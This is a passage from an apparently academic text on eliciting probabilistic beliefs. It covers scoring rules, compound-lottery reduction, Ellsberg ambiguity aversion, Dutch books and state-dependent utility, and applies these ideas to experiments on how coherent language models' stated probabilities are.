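2. A computer draws a chance *x* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
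3. If *x* is at most *r*, she receives a bet that pays £10 if it rains.
4. If *x* is above *r*, she receives a lottery that pays £10 with chance *x*.

As with the random sale price, any report other than her credence risks leaving her with the option she likes less. Her overall chance of winning is

(1 + *p*²)/2 − (*r* − *p*)²/2,

which is 74.5% for an honest report of 0.7. Misreporting by 0.1 costs her half a percentage point, compared with one point under the binarized rule, so her incentive to be careful is even weaker.

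The list described earlier is another form of this mechanism. Each row offers a choice between the bet and a lottery, and the experimenter plays out one row at random.

### Combining an event with a random device

Under the binarized rule, the forecaster's report gives her one ticket that counts if it rains and another that counts if it stays dry. As before, she must reduce the two to a single chance of winning and prefer a higher chance. Healy calls the first requirement subjective-objective reduction, because it combines her own credence with the known chances of a device. The better-known form of the reduction of compound lotteries combines the known chances of two devices.

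Suppose that, instead of working out the total, she values each ticket at the square root of its winning chance and averages these values using her credence. The numbers in the earlier table of utilities stay the same but now refer to chances instead of money, so her best report is again about 0.65. Paying in chances removes the effect of her attitude to money, but the distortion returns if she has a similar attitude to tickets.

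Healy showed that the rule works at every scale only if reduction holds. Changing the scale changes which pairs of tickets are available. For honesty to be the best choice at every scale, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain must always be willing to give up 3 percentage points of winning chance on a rainy day for 7 points on a dry one. If she always trades at that rate, she ranks pairs of tickets by their overall chance of winning, as reduction requires.

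The list of choices avoids this assumption because the forecaster never has to combine the bet with the lottery. If she answers honestly in every row, she gets her preferred option whichever row the computer selects, so she can't do better by answering differently. She only has to recognise this as a good reason to answer honestly, a principle called statewise dominance. So someone who can't multiply chances, or doesn't want to be guided by them, can still report her matching probability. That number may differ from her credence if she is averse to ambiguity, meaning she prefers known chances to unknown ones.

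Economists have disagreed about whether paying in chances requires assuming the reduction of compound lotteries. In 2013, Alvaro Sandroni and Eran Shmaya proposed a mechanism that uses a proper scoring rule to pay in chances. In *A Note on Sandroni-Shmaya Belief Elicitation Mechanism*, Carvalho writes that they claimed it needed only probabilistic sophistication and dominance (here, preferring a higher chance of the prize), but argues that it also needs reduction.

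The answer seems to depend on which gambles the subject's probability function covers. Suppose the random device is a bag of 100 numbered balls. A subject who reports 0.7 wins if it rains and the ball's number is 91 or lower, or if it stays dry and the number is 51 or lower. If she has one probability function for every combination of weather and ball, and treats the two as independent, this gamble has a 79% chance of winning, and probabilistic sophistication already requires her to rank it by that chance. But she might be sophisticated only about simple bets, such as £10 if it rains. The assumption would then not cover how she ranks bets that pay in tickets, and Carvalho would be right that we also need reduction. His view is safer for experimenters, because people who handle simple bets well may not handle compound ones the same way.

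### Whether people reduce compound lotteries

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, offered subjects bets on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns. Each urn held ten balls, all red or black:

- Urn 1 held five of each colour.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mixture.
- Urn 3 held a number of red balls that the experimenter would draw at random from 0 to 10.
- Urn 4 would be either all red or all black, with equal chances.

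Subjects chose a colour for each urn and then named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A correct bet paid 2 Canadian dollars for the first 104 subjects and 20 dollars for another 38. Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give a 50% chance of winning, so a person who reduces compound lotteries should give them the same price, but only 23 of the 142 subjects did.

The subjects who failed to reduce compound lotteries were largely those who cared about ambiguity. Of the 114 who priced the unknown mixture differently from the urn with five of each colour, 113 failed to reduce, compared with 6 of the other 28.

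These figures may exaggerate how rarely people reduce. Halevy counted subjects as reducing only if they gave three identical prices, so someone who reduced but moved a slider carelessly would have been counted as not reducing. The selling mechanism may also give misleading prices when subjects don't reduce, as Halevy acknowledges. He replies that the patterns were too regular to be noise, and he found them again with the larger prizes and more thorough instructions.

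Later experiments had more mixed results. *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* found a much weaker link between attitudes to ambiguity and failure to reduce compound lotteries, and most of its ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce them. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), by contrast, most subjects, both policymakers and students, did reduce compound lotteries with known chances if the chances were simple enough. A binarized rule that offers a 91% chance of the prize in one case and 51% in the other is not especially simple, and the forecaster also has to use her own credence instead of a known chance.

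### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

To test the binarized rule, Danz and colleagues told students the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 2 in 10, and then asked for the probability that the selected urn was red. They told all the students that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the $8 prize, but gave different groups different amounts of information about how the payment worked. They counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false.

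| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all stated chances | False reports, stated chances other than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The winning chances for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| That honesty was best, and a description of the rule without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |

Students who saw the winning chances misreported about twice as often as those who learned only that honesty was best. Their false reports also tended to move towards 0.5. In another group, students learned about the winning chances gradually through feedback, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

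Reporting a number closer to 0.5 is attractive because it improves the chance of winning if the computer picked the less likely urn. A student who believes the urn is red with probability 0.99, and reports that, has a 2% chance of winning if it turns out to be blue. Reporting 0.89 instead raises this to 21%, and lowers the chance of winning if the urn is red only from 99.99% to 98.79%. The student's overall chance of winning falls by one percentage point. One student reported 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked.

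The calculator showed students the overall chance of winning for each possible report, so they could reduce the compound lottery without doing the arithmetic. Danz and colleagues compared the groups to estimate why students who saw the winning chances made false reports when the stated chance was not 0.5. They estimate that failure to reduce explained about 25% of these false reports, that 38% would have happened without any information about the payment, and that the remaining 37% came from some other feature of the incentives, perhaps a wish to hedge. This breakdown is rough, partly because the calculator's effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). But many students who had the calculator still made false reports, so difficulty with multiplication probably isn't the whole explanation. Danz and colleagues also measured students' attitudes to risk separately and found that they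 didn't predict who would misreport.

They also removed the belief question. They gave 162 students a list of 11 pairs of tickets, the same pairs that the binarized rule offers for reports from 0 to 1. They told the students that the red ticket would count with a chance of 20% or 30%, and asked them to choose a pair. Most students didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and those who chose another pair more often picked one whose tickets had more similar chances. Confusion about how to report a belief can't explain these choices, because the students weren't asked for one.

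The misreporting can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which participants estimated their chance of winning a tournament. Men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well when participants were told only that honesty was best. The gap was 4 points, and could have been due to chance, among participants who saw the winning chances.

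These results are consistent with Hossain and Okui's finding that the binarized rule does better than the quadratic one, because the better of two rules can still produce worse reports when people see how it works. Danz and colleagues found a similar effect for the quadratic rule, where false reports rose from 25.6% to 39.2% for stated chances other than 0.5. But if subjects report honestly mainly when they can't see the incentives, the experimenter is relying on their trust in the instructions rather than their desire for the prize.

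### Calculating a chance and choosing by it

Reduction requires a subject to calculate the overall chance of winning a compound lottery and then to choose by that chance. A language model could fail at either step. A model that correctly answers "79%" when asked for the two tickets' chance of winning has shown that it can do the arithmetic, but it might still prefer a plain lottery with a 75% chance.

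Earlier experiments don't separate the two steps well. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 without reasoning sometimes chose the wrong action even when they gave it the probability, but they had instructed it to minimise expected cost. Buchanan and Foster gave no such instruction, but they described each portfolio by a single mean and standard deviation, so the models they tested had no stages to combine.

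A direct test could adapt Halevy's urns. The experimenter would describe several gambles for the same prize, all with a 60% overall chance of winning:

- a draw from a bag in which 60 of the 100 balls win;
- a coin toss that leads to a bag with 90 winning balls on heads and a bag with 30 on tails;
- a draw that leads to a certain win with a 60% chance, and to a certain loss otherwise.

She would offer each gamble against a plain lottery whose chance rises from 40% to 80%, and record the chance at which the model switches. She would present the options in both orders. She would not tell the model to maximise its chance of winning, because a model that obeyed would pass regardless of its preferences. In separate conversations, she would ask for the overall chance of each gamble. She would then repeat the choices with the overall chance written next to each gamble, as the calculator did for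 Danz and colleagues' students.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model switches at about 60% for every gamble | It ranks the gambles as reduction requires |
| It calculates 60% correctly, but switches at 52% for two-stage gambles, even when told the overall chance | It dislikes compound gambles, so the assumption is false of it |
| It miscalculates, and switches at 60% once told the overall chance | Its arithmetic is poor, but its choices follow the overall chance |
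| Its switching points vary with order and wording, and no ranking predicts them | It may have no preference for the assumption to describe |

A model's results could differ depending on whether it answers immediately or reasons first, because reasoning lets it calculate. Passing would still not show that the model wants the prize.

A model told that the chance of red is 0.3 and then asked for the probability of red could copy the number from the prompt without considering the payment. It would be better to test the binarized rule with the choice between pairs of tickets. The best pair for a 30% chance of red gives a 51% chance of winning on red and 91% on blue, and neither number appears in the statement of the chance. If a model chose that pair, the experimenter could replace the urn with an event such as rain, for which the model would have to supply its own estimate. She could then check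 whether the pair it chose implied the same probability of rain as the point at which it switched from a bet on rain to a lottery.

When scores serve as training rewards, reduction requires no assumption about the model, because averaging over many events and draws combines the chances whatever the model prefers. Suppose a developer replaces the quadratic score with a reward of 1 or 0, and makes the chance of a 1 equal to the score. If a model reports 0.7 for events that happen 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.79, the same as under the quadratic score. The extra randomness makes training noisier, so a developer would usually do better to use the score itself. An exception is when the square-root formula from the last section is applied to the rewards. The formula leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the best report would stay at 0.7.

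## Whether choices reveal a single probability function

A list of choices between a bet and a lottery gives the experimenter a matching probability, even if the forecaster doesn't reduce compound lotteries to a single chance of winning. To treat that number as her credence, the experimenter must also assume that her choices among bets reflect a single probability function. This assumption is weaker than expected utility, but many people violate it. It is also hard to test on a language model, because the model may act as a different subject each time it answers a question.

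### Probabilistic sophistication

The economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler introduced the assumption of probabilistic sophistication in 1992. Under this assumption, a subject's choices among bets depend only on the probability of each prize under a single probability function *P*. She is indifferent between two bets that give every prize the same probability under *P*, and she prefers a bet that shifts probability towards better prizes. If she thinks rain is exactly as likely as a home win in tonight's match, she should therefore be indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £10 if the home team wins.

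This leaves open how she weighs chances against amounts of money, so it permits choices that expected utility forbids. The best-known are those in the Allais paradox. *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024) describes a version in which people choose between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400. The experimenter then adds a 66% chance of $2,400 to both options, which makes the second a certain $2,400. This raises the expected utility of both options equally, so under expected utility it shouldn't change which one a person prefers. But 83% of people chose the $2,500 gamble in the first case and only 18% in the second. Since the experimenter stated all the chances, a person who switches this way may still be ranking gambles purely by the chances of their prizes.

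In every row of the forecaster's list, both options offer the same £10 prize. If she is probabilistically sophisticated and her credence in rain is 0.7, she regards the bet on rain as a 70% chance of £10, so she chooses the bet when the lottery's chance is below 70% and the lottery when its chance is above 70%. Her utility for money doesn't affect these choices. Treating a 70% chance as if it were 53% doesn't affect them either, because she applies the same distortion to the bet and the lottery.

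Payment in money requires more than probabilistic sophistication. Under the quadratic rule with a top payment of £10, a report of 0.7 pays £9.10 if it rains and £5.10 if it stays dry, while a report of 0.65 pays about £8.78 and £5.78. Both reports give her a 70% chance of the larger payment. That assumption doesn't determine which she will prefer, since her preference depends on how much she values the extra money in each case.

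Probabilistic sophistication also implies what Healy calls stakes independence, which means that the matching probability does not depend on the size of the prize. If the forecaster switched at 0.7 for a £10 prize and at 0.6 for a £1,000 prize, the experimenter would have two possible values for the forecaster's credence and no obvious reason to choose either.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard counterexample in 1961. In the version in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they consider red and black equally likely in both. Yet many prefer to bet on the known urn whether they are betting on red or black, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

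Suppose an experimenter elicits the forecaster's matching probabilities for the unknown urn and gets 0.4 for red and 0.4 for black. Each number is well defined, because she prefers the bet on red to a lottery with a 39% chance of the same prize but prefers a 41% lottery to the bet, and does the same with black. The ball must be red or black, so every probability function gives the two colours a total of 1. Her numbers add up to 0.8, so no probability function can account for both. The shortfall can't be explained by her distorting the chances, because the distortion would affect the lotteries as much as the bets.

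### What the two numbers measure

One theory says that she considers a range of chances possible and judges each bet by the worst of them. If the chance of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, then so could the chance of black, and in each case the worst is 0.4. A more general theory lets her give some weight to the best case as well. Many combinations of range and weight then lead to the same matching probabilities:

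| Chances of red she considers possible | Weight on the worst case | Matching probability for red and for black |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

So a matching probability of 0.4 reflects both what she believes about the urn and how much she dislikes not knowing the odds. The experimenter can infer that ambiguity affected her choices because her two matching probabilities sum to less than 1, but can't separate her belief from her attitude to ambiguity with those two numbers alone.

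With an urn, symmetry is a reason to correct both numbers to 0.5, but the weather has no such symmetry. Suppose her matching probabilities are 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain. Adding the same amount to each so that they sum to 1 gives a credence of 0.7 in rain, while dividing each by their total gives 0.75. If she judges bets by the worst case, her choices fit a range from 0.6 to 0.8 and give no reason to pick any point within it, so she may have no single credence for the correction to recover.

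The binarized scoring rule would hide ambiguity aversion. Reporting 0.6 for rain gives a subject the same pair of tickets as reporting 0.4 for no rain, so if she picks the pair she likes best each time, her two reports will add up to 1 whatever her attitude to ambiguity. An experimenter who wants to check for ambiguity aversion by adding the reports has to use matching probabilities instead.

Even worst-case reasoning doesn't explain everyone's choices. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023), 55% of a representative sample of 708 Americans preferred a bet with known chances to an ambiguous bet that always gave them a better chance of winning. A matching probability elicited from such a person could lie below every probability she considers possible. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) found that people made an Ellsberg-like choice just as often in an experiment where the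 classical models of ambiguity aversion rule it out. Some people may also suspect that the experimenter knows what is in the urn. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that somebody does know in typical experiments, so people may be avoiding a bet against a better-informed party.

Other people seem to satisfy the assumption. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the chances were unknown as when they were known. But subjects varied considerably, and theories other than expected utility had more to explain when the chances were unknown. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a particular subject's matching probability is unaffected by ambiguity aversion.

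Scholars also disagree about whether the subjects are making a mistake. Helzner (2026), in *From Insurance to Urns*, distinguishes three views. Many psychologists treat ambiguity aversion as a bias. Ellsberg thought the choices could be a reasonable response to not knowing the chances. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that a person facing the unknown urn may have an incomplete ranking of the bets, in which neither is better and they aren't equally good. On Levi's view, a forecaster who can't rank the bet on red against lotteries from 40% to 60% must still switch at some row to finish the list, but that row doesn't measure her matching probability, because she doesn't have one.

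### How little an experimenter can assume

*Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* studies methods that infer something about a person's probabilities from pairwise choices among bets. It proves that, for several known lists, no method of any kind can elicit the same information under weaker assumptions. It also finds that, under broad conditions, lists in general need either the same assumptions as scoring rules or weaker ones.

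The assumptions an experimenter needs also depend on what she wants to know. Suppose she asks about the percentage of days next month on which it will rain. Healy shows that a list can elicit the forecaster's median for this number, the value it is as likely to reach as not, by offering choices between £10 if the percentage reaches a given level and a 50% chance of £10. To elicit the mean, the list has to offer a ticket whose chance of winning equals the percentage, and the forecaster has to value this uncertain chance at its average. Eliciting the median doesn't require this linearity assumption.

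An experimenter worried about ambiguity could also leave out the lotteries. She could offer a choice between £10 if at least 40% of the days are rainy and £10 if fewer are, then vary the threshold until the forecaster finds the two bets equally good. Neither bet has known chances, so a general preference for known chances wouldn't favour either. In Ellsberg's example, the forecaster treats red and black from the unknown urn alike, and her choices conflict with a single probability function only when she compares either colour with a known lottery. But without lotteries, the experimenter learns only which of two events the forecaster considers more likely, and often has to ask many more questions to estimate the probability she assigns to either.

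None of this shows that a subject satisfies even the weakest assumption. A method can recover information about a subject's probability function only if the subject has one.

### Ellsberg's choices put to language models

Nobandegani and colleagues gave an early version of GPT-4 another of Ellsberg's examples. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The model first chose between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is yellow. It then chose between winning $100 if the ball is red or black and winning $100 if it is yellow or black. The second pair adds black to both bets, so a subject who thinks red more likely than yellow should prefer the bet that includes red in both pairs. Most people choose red in the first pair (60%) and yellow or black in the second (72%), and GPT-4 made the same two choices.

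The researchers ran the model at a temperature of 0, and its answers included reasons. The reason for the first choice was that there might be no yellow balls, which resembles judging a bet by its worst case. The reason for the second was that the 60 black and yellow balls gave a higher chance of winning. That is wrong as stated, because betting on red and black gives the better chance if there are fewer than 30 yellow balls. When the prompt included a general principle about ignoring what two options have in common, the model chose consistently. It may have corrected an error or simply applied the principle it was given.

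In the Allais problems, GPT-4 calculated expected values and chose as expected utility requires. Its different treatment of unknown chances is a bigger problem for belief elicitation than Allais violations would have been. An experimenter could still use a list with a subject who violates expected utility when the chances are known. But the list depends on comparing known chances with unknown ones, and a subject who treats the two differently undermines that comparison.

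Small open models show a stronger pattern in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). They chose between a known 50/50 gamble and an urn with unknown chances, for prizes of different sizes. Most of them picked the known gamble almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The paper also tested steering the models towards sadness, because sadness makes people more neutral towards ambiguity in some studies. One steering method reduced the preference for the known gamble in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and in a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B.

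A choice rate near 100% doesn't show that the aversion is strong. A model that is indifferent between the two bets might always choose the known one, and breaking ties this way is compatible with probabilistic sophistication. GPT-4's choices are also compatible with it if GPT-4 treated red and yellow as equally likely. An experimenter could test for tie-breaking by adding a dollar to the prize for the ambiguous bet. If the model still chose the known bet for each colour, tie-breaking couldn't explain its choices, and the experimenter could then use a list of lotteries to measure the size of the aversion.

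Helzner used a larger set of urns to estimate how closely GPT-4o and Claude followed expected utility. He wrote 30 gambles with prizes from $0 to $3. Some prompts state every ball count, others give only limits such as "at least 15", and the most ambiguous give the count for only one colour. Each model made 1,500 choices across five temperatures, with every problem presented in three orders. Helzner's statistical model assigns one definite probability to each outcome of an ambiguous gamble, so, as he notes, it can't detect ambiguity aversion. Someone could use the same gambles to test for ambiguity aversion by analysing the ambiguous ones separately with a statistical model that allows for it.

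### De Finetti's theorem as a test

Most of the evidence about models concerns the probabilities they state. De Finetti's Dutch-book theorem gives a way to check whether a set of stated probabilities fits some probability function. If each probability is the price at which anyone may buy or sell a bet that pays £1 when the event happens, the probabilities fit exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against the model, meaning a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money.

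Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the prices match a probability function, every combination of bets has an expected profit of zero under that function. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so none exists. The proof of the other half, that any other prices allow a Dutch book, represents each outcome as a point, with a coordinate of 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each that doesn't. With only the two events rain and no rain, the points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent pairs of probabilities are the weighted averages of these points, which form the straight line between them, and (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line. With more events, the line becomes a solid shape with flat sides. A flat surface can always separate this shape from a point outside it, and the direction of that surface gives the stakes for a Dutch book.

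Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned this into a measure of incoherence. If *p*ᵢ is the probability a model states for event *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't, they choose stakes *b*ᵢ to make the smallest possible profit,

minⱼ Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ),

as large as they can. A negative stake means selling a bet, and the sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1. A linear program, a standard method for problems of this form, finds the best stakes exactly. The resulting guaranteed profit, which they call the arbitrage profit, is zero for coherent probabilities. It also equals the smallest amount *d* such that changing each probability by no more than *d* could make them coherent.

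They tested 15 models on 100 stock market cases, with 365,100 requests in total. Each prompt gave 60 daily returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a certain range. Three boundaries, at zero and one standard deviation on either side of it, divide the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events. In the main experiment, the models answered each question in a separate session.

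One set of answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that Andrews and Sarkar used for most of their tests:

| Event | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buy one third |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buy one third |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sell one third |

The first two events together make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.2611 for the first two bets and receives 0.2722 for the third. If the return falls between −1 and 1, she collects a third of a unit and pays out a third of a unit. Otherwise, none of the bets pays out. In both cases she keeps the difference of 0.0111 between what she received and what she paid for the bets.

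That case was unusually incoherent for GPT-OSS-120B, whose average profit of 0.002 was the lowest of the 15 models. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared error of a model's forecasts) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

The quadratic penalty helps explain the contrast. The true chances are coherent, so a guaranteed profit of 0.2 means that at least one stated probability is 0.2 or more away from the truth. An error of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the expected squared error on that question. If the other 13 answers were perfect, this would raise the average across all 14 by only about 0.003. A forecaster can also be coherent but inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

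Sampling noise doesn't explain GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. The way Andrews and Sarkar asked mattered more:

| Change to the prompt | Incoherence compared with the main experiment |
|---|---|
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | lower |
| Ask about all 14 events together | almost none |
| Add a count of past returns in each range | lower |
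| Tell the model to start from such a count | much higher |
| Name the company | slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | much higher |

They also added irrelevant notes from the person asking. Most of these increased incoherence, including a note that the person had drunk coffee that morning. The largest increases, up to tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and from one claiming little knowledge of forecasting but a gut feeling of around 70%. A change in the model's view of the stock could have shifted all the probabilities together and kept them coherent. The 70% figure may instead raise the answers for both an event and its opposite, which would make their total exceed 1.

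### What incoherent reports show

The Dutch book treats each stated probability as a price at which the model would both buy and sell a bet. The models in this experiment never agreed to do either, and a subject's choices may not support that assumption. The forecaster with matching probabilities of 0.4 for red and 0.4 for black might pay 40p for a £1 bet on either colour but demand 60p to sell one. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her at those prices, because anyone who sold her both bets would receive 80p and owe her £1, and anyone who bought both from her would pay £1.20 to get £1 back. But if we took 0.4 as her price for both buying and selling, the linear program would find a guaranteed profit of 0.1.

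Stated probabilities can fit a single probability function when choices don't, and vice versa. The same forecaster, asked directly, might say "50%" for each colour, which is coherent, even though her choices violate probabilistic sophistication. Conversely, a model might state 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite but choose among bets as if both were 0.5. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that incoherent reports can be honest, because a decision maker may hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution. It therefore tests separately whether a model's reports are coherent and whether they match its decisions.

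If beliefs belong to instances, answers from separate conversations can conflict without any instance being incoherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models were less coherent across conversations than within one. Probabilities from different conversations often failed to add up to 1, were higher for a narrower event than for a broader one that includes it, or changed when the same event was described differently. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent.

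GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it answered all 14 questions together. This might mean that each instance has coherent beliefs, or only that the model worked out its later answers from its earlier ones.

Even if separate sessions are separate subjects, two sessions that differ only in the question have the same weights and the same 60 returns, unlike two forecasters with different charts. If one stored estimate of the stock's prospects determined every answer, the answers would be consistent with one another. They aren't, which is evidence that the question itself helps to produce the number. An experimenter who asked about only one event wouldn't see the inconsistency and might mistake the answer for a settled opinion.

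Training could produce this kind of dependence on context even in a perfect predictor of text. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a body of text by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Suppose the first author wrote 70% of the formal passages and the second wrote 70% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Each figure is right as a prediction about the text, because style is evidence of who wrote a passage. But a bettor could buy a £1 bet on the claim for 30p after an informal question, sell it for 70p after a formal one, and keep 40p whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy argues that a model that answers questions should ignore the user's choice of style, because it is no evidence about the claim. In his experiments on small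 models, probabilities from questions in one format were nearly coherent, but bets across formats or on a claim and its negation could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

He also trained models against a program that looked for Dutch books. This greatly reduced incoherence, but the largest model he tested, with 7 billion weights, became almost completely confident about most items as its incoherence fell to near zero. A model can therefore easily become coherent without having sensible beliefs, and rewarding coherence may make its reports less informative.

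Beliefs should also fit together over time. Suppose a model states that the chance of rain is 0.3, and that dark clouds appear on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Bayes' theorem says that after seeing dark clouds it should state

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models depart from Bayesian updating and compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation, and Chen and colleagues infer that the probabilities fed into the calculation were wrong. For example, if dark clouds really appear on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, the correct answer is about 0.79. A model that answers 0.75 directly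 is then closer to the truth than the 0.63 implied by its own figures, even though its answer is inconsistent with them. So when a model's numbers conflict, we can't tell from the conflict alone which of them reflects its best information.

A model's stated estimates may also be less coherent than its internal ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' verbal estimates in games with estimates read from their internal states. In the early rounds, the internal estimates followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the verbal ones did, though both drifted away from it as the games went on. Someone who looks for beliefs in a model's activations could therefore accept all the evidence that its reports are incoherent, but attribute much of the incoherence to the way the model puts its estimates into words.

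Testing whether a model's choices reveal a single probability function would require offering it bets. An experimenter could run one choice list for rain and another for no rain in two copies of the same conversation, varying the order of the options, the size of the prize and some irrelevant remarks. If the matching probabilities stayed at 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, and the two copies count as one subject, the model's choices would not reveal a single probability function, which would suggest that it dislikes ambiguity. If the sum of the two probabilities instead ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 depending on the remarks, there would be little reason to think that the model had a matching probability for either event.

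## Utility that does not depend on the event

Suppose the forecaster's matching probabilities are 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. Her choices fit a single probability function, but 0.7 may still not be her credence. If she needs a taxi home when it rains, £10 is worth more to her on a wet evening than on a dry one, which economists call state-dependent utility. Her choices then reflect both how likely she thinks rain is and how much she would want the money if it rained. As with the investor who valued money more after a crash, her choices among bets can't show whether her utility is state-dependent, so the experimenter must either assume that it isn't or find other evidence.

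### Two people, one report

Let *k*₁ be how much better off the prize makes her if it rains, and *k*₀ how much better off it makes her if it stays dry. Under the binarized scoring rule, a report of *r* has an expected value of

*pk*₁[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)*k*₀[1 − *r*²].

Setting the slope to zero gives *pk*₁(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*)*k*₀*r*, so her best report is

*r* = *pk*₁ / (*pk*₁ + (1 − *p*)*k*₀).

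Someone whose credence in rain is 0.5, and who values the prize twice as much when it rains, should report 2/3, the same report as someone whose credence is 2/3 and who values the prize equally in all weather.

A list of choices between the bet and a lottery gives the same number. To the investor, the bet is worth *pk*₁ and a lottery with chance *m* is worth *m*(*pk*₁ + (1 − *p*)*k*₀). These are equal when *m* is 2/3, so paying in chances doesn't remove the distortion. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that almost every elicitation method has this weakness because it amounts to a choice among bets.

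If the prize is worth twice as much to the forecaster when it rains, she reports twice the odds of rain that she believes, so a credence of 0.1 becomes a report of 0.18 and a credence of 0.9 becomes 0.95. This distortion moves all her reports in the same direction, whereas risk aversion moves them towards 0.5.

Checking her choices for coherence doesn't help either. If her credence in rain is 0.5 and rain doubles the value of every prize, her matching probabilities are 2/3 for rain and 1/3 for no rain. These add up to 1, so they show no sign of ambiguity aversion, and nobody can make a Dutch book against her. They are also the same for a £10 prize as for a £1,000 prize.

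Hating rain doesn't distort a forecaster's report if it lowers their utility by the same amount whether or not they win the prize. *k*₁ and *k*₀ include only the difference the prize makes to utility, so the dislike cancels out. For the same reason, the umbrella shop's profits didn't matter to a forecaster who valued every pound equally.

### How the theorems avoid the problem

Savage's axioms require a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state. They also require that her choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler theorem in which each state leads to a lottery with known chances. They required the person to rank these lotteries the same way in every state.

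Someone who prefers an umbrella to a sun hat when it rains, and the hat to the umbrella when it doesn't, violates these axioms. But someone who values every sum of money twice as much in the rain satisfies them, because doubling all the values leaves their order unchanged. The theorems then say that exactly one credence function fits her choices if her utility is the same in every state. Savage took that function to be her credence, but others fit her choices equally well:

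| Credence in rain | Value of the prize if it rains | Value of the prize if it stays dry | Credence times value, rain and dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 and 1/2 |
| 9/10 | 10/9 | 5 | 1 and 1/2 |

Expected utility depends only on the products in the last column, so people with these three credences would make the same choice between any two bets for this prize. We could add a row for any other credence between 0 and 1.

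An experimenter can check the axioms to test whether some description of a person's choices uses the same utility in every state. Even if one does, choices among bets can't establish that it is the true description, a distinction Tsakas (2025) makes in *Belief identification by proxy*. Aumann and Savage discussed this difficulty in letters. According to Tsakas, Savage admitted that it was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

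In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that even requiring a prize to have constant utility may not determine a person's credences. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between winning $1 if the rate is 100 and winning $1 if it is 150. If a dollar is worth the same to him in both cases, his credence in each rate is 0.5. But the prizes are also worth 100 yen and 150 yen respectively. If a yen is worth the same to him in both cases, and he values small sums linearly, then 100*p* = 150(1 − *p*), where *p* is his credence that the rate will be 100, so *p* is 0.6.

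Both descriptions fit all his choices and assume constant utility, but for different prizes. A dollar and a yen can't both keep their value when the exchange rate changes. The axioms therefore give a unique probability only after the experimenter has decided which prize to treat as constant in value.

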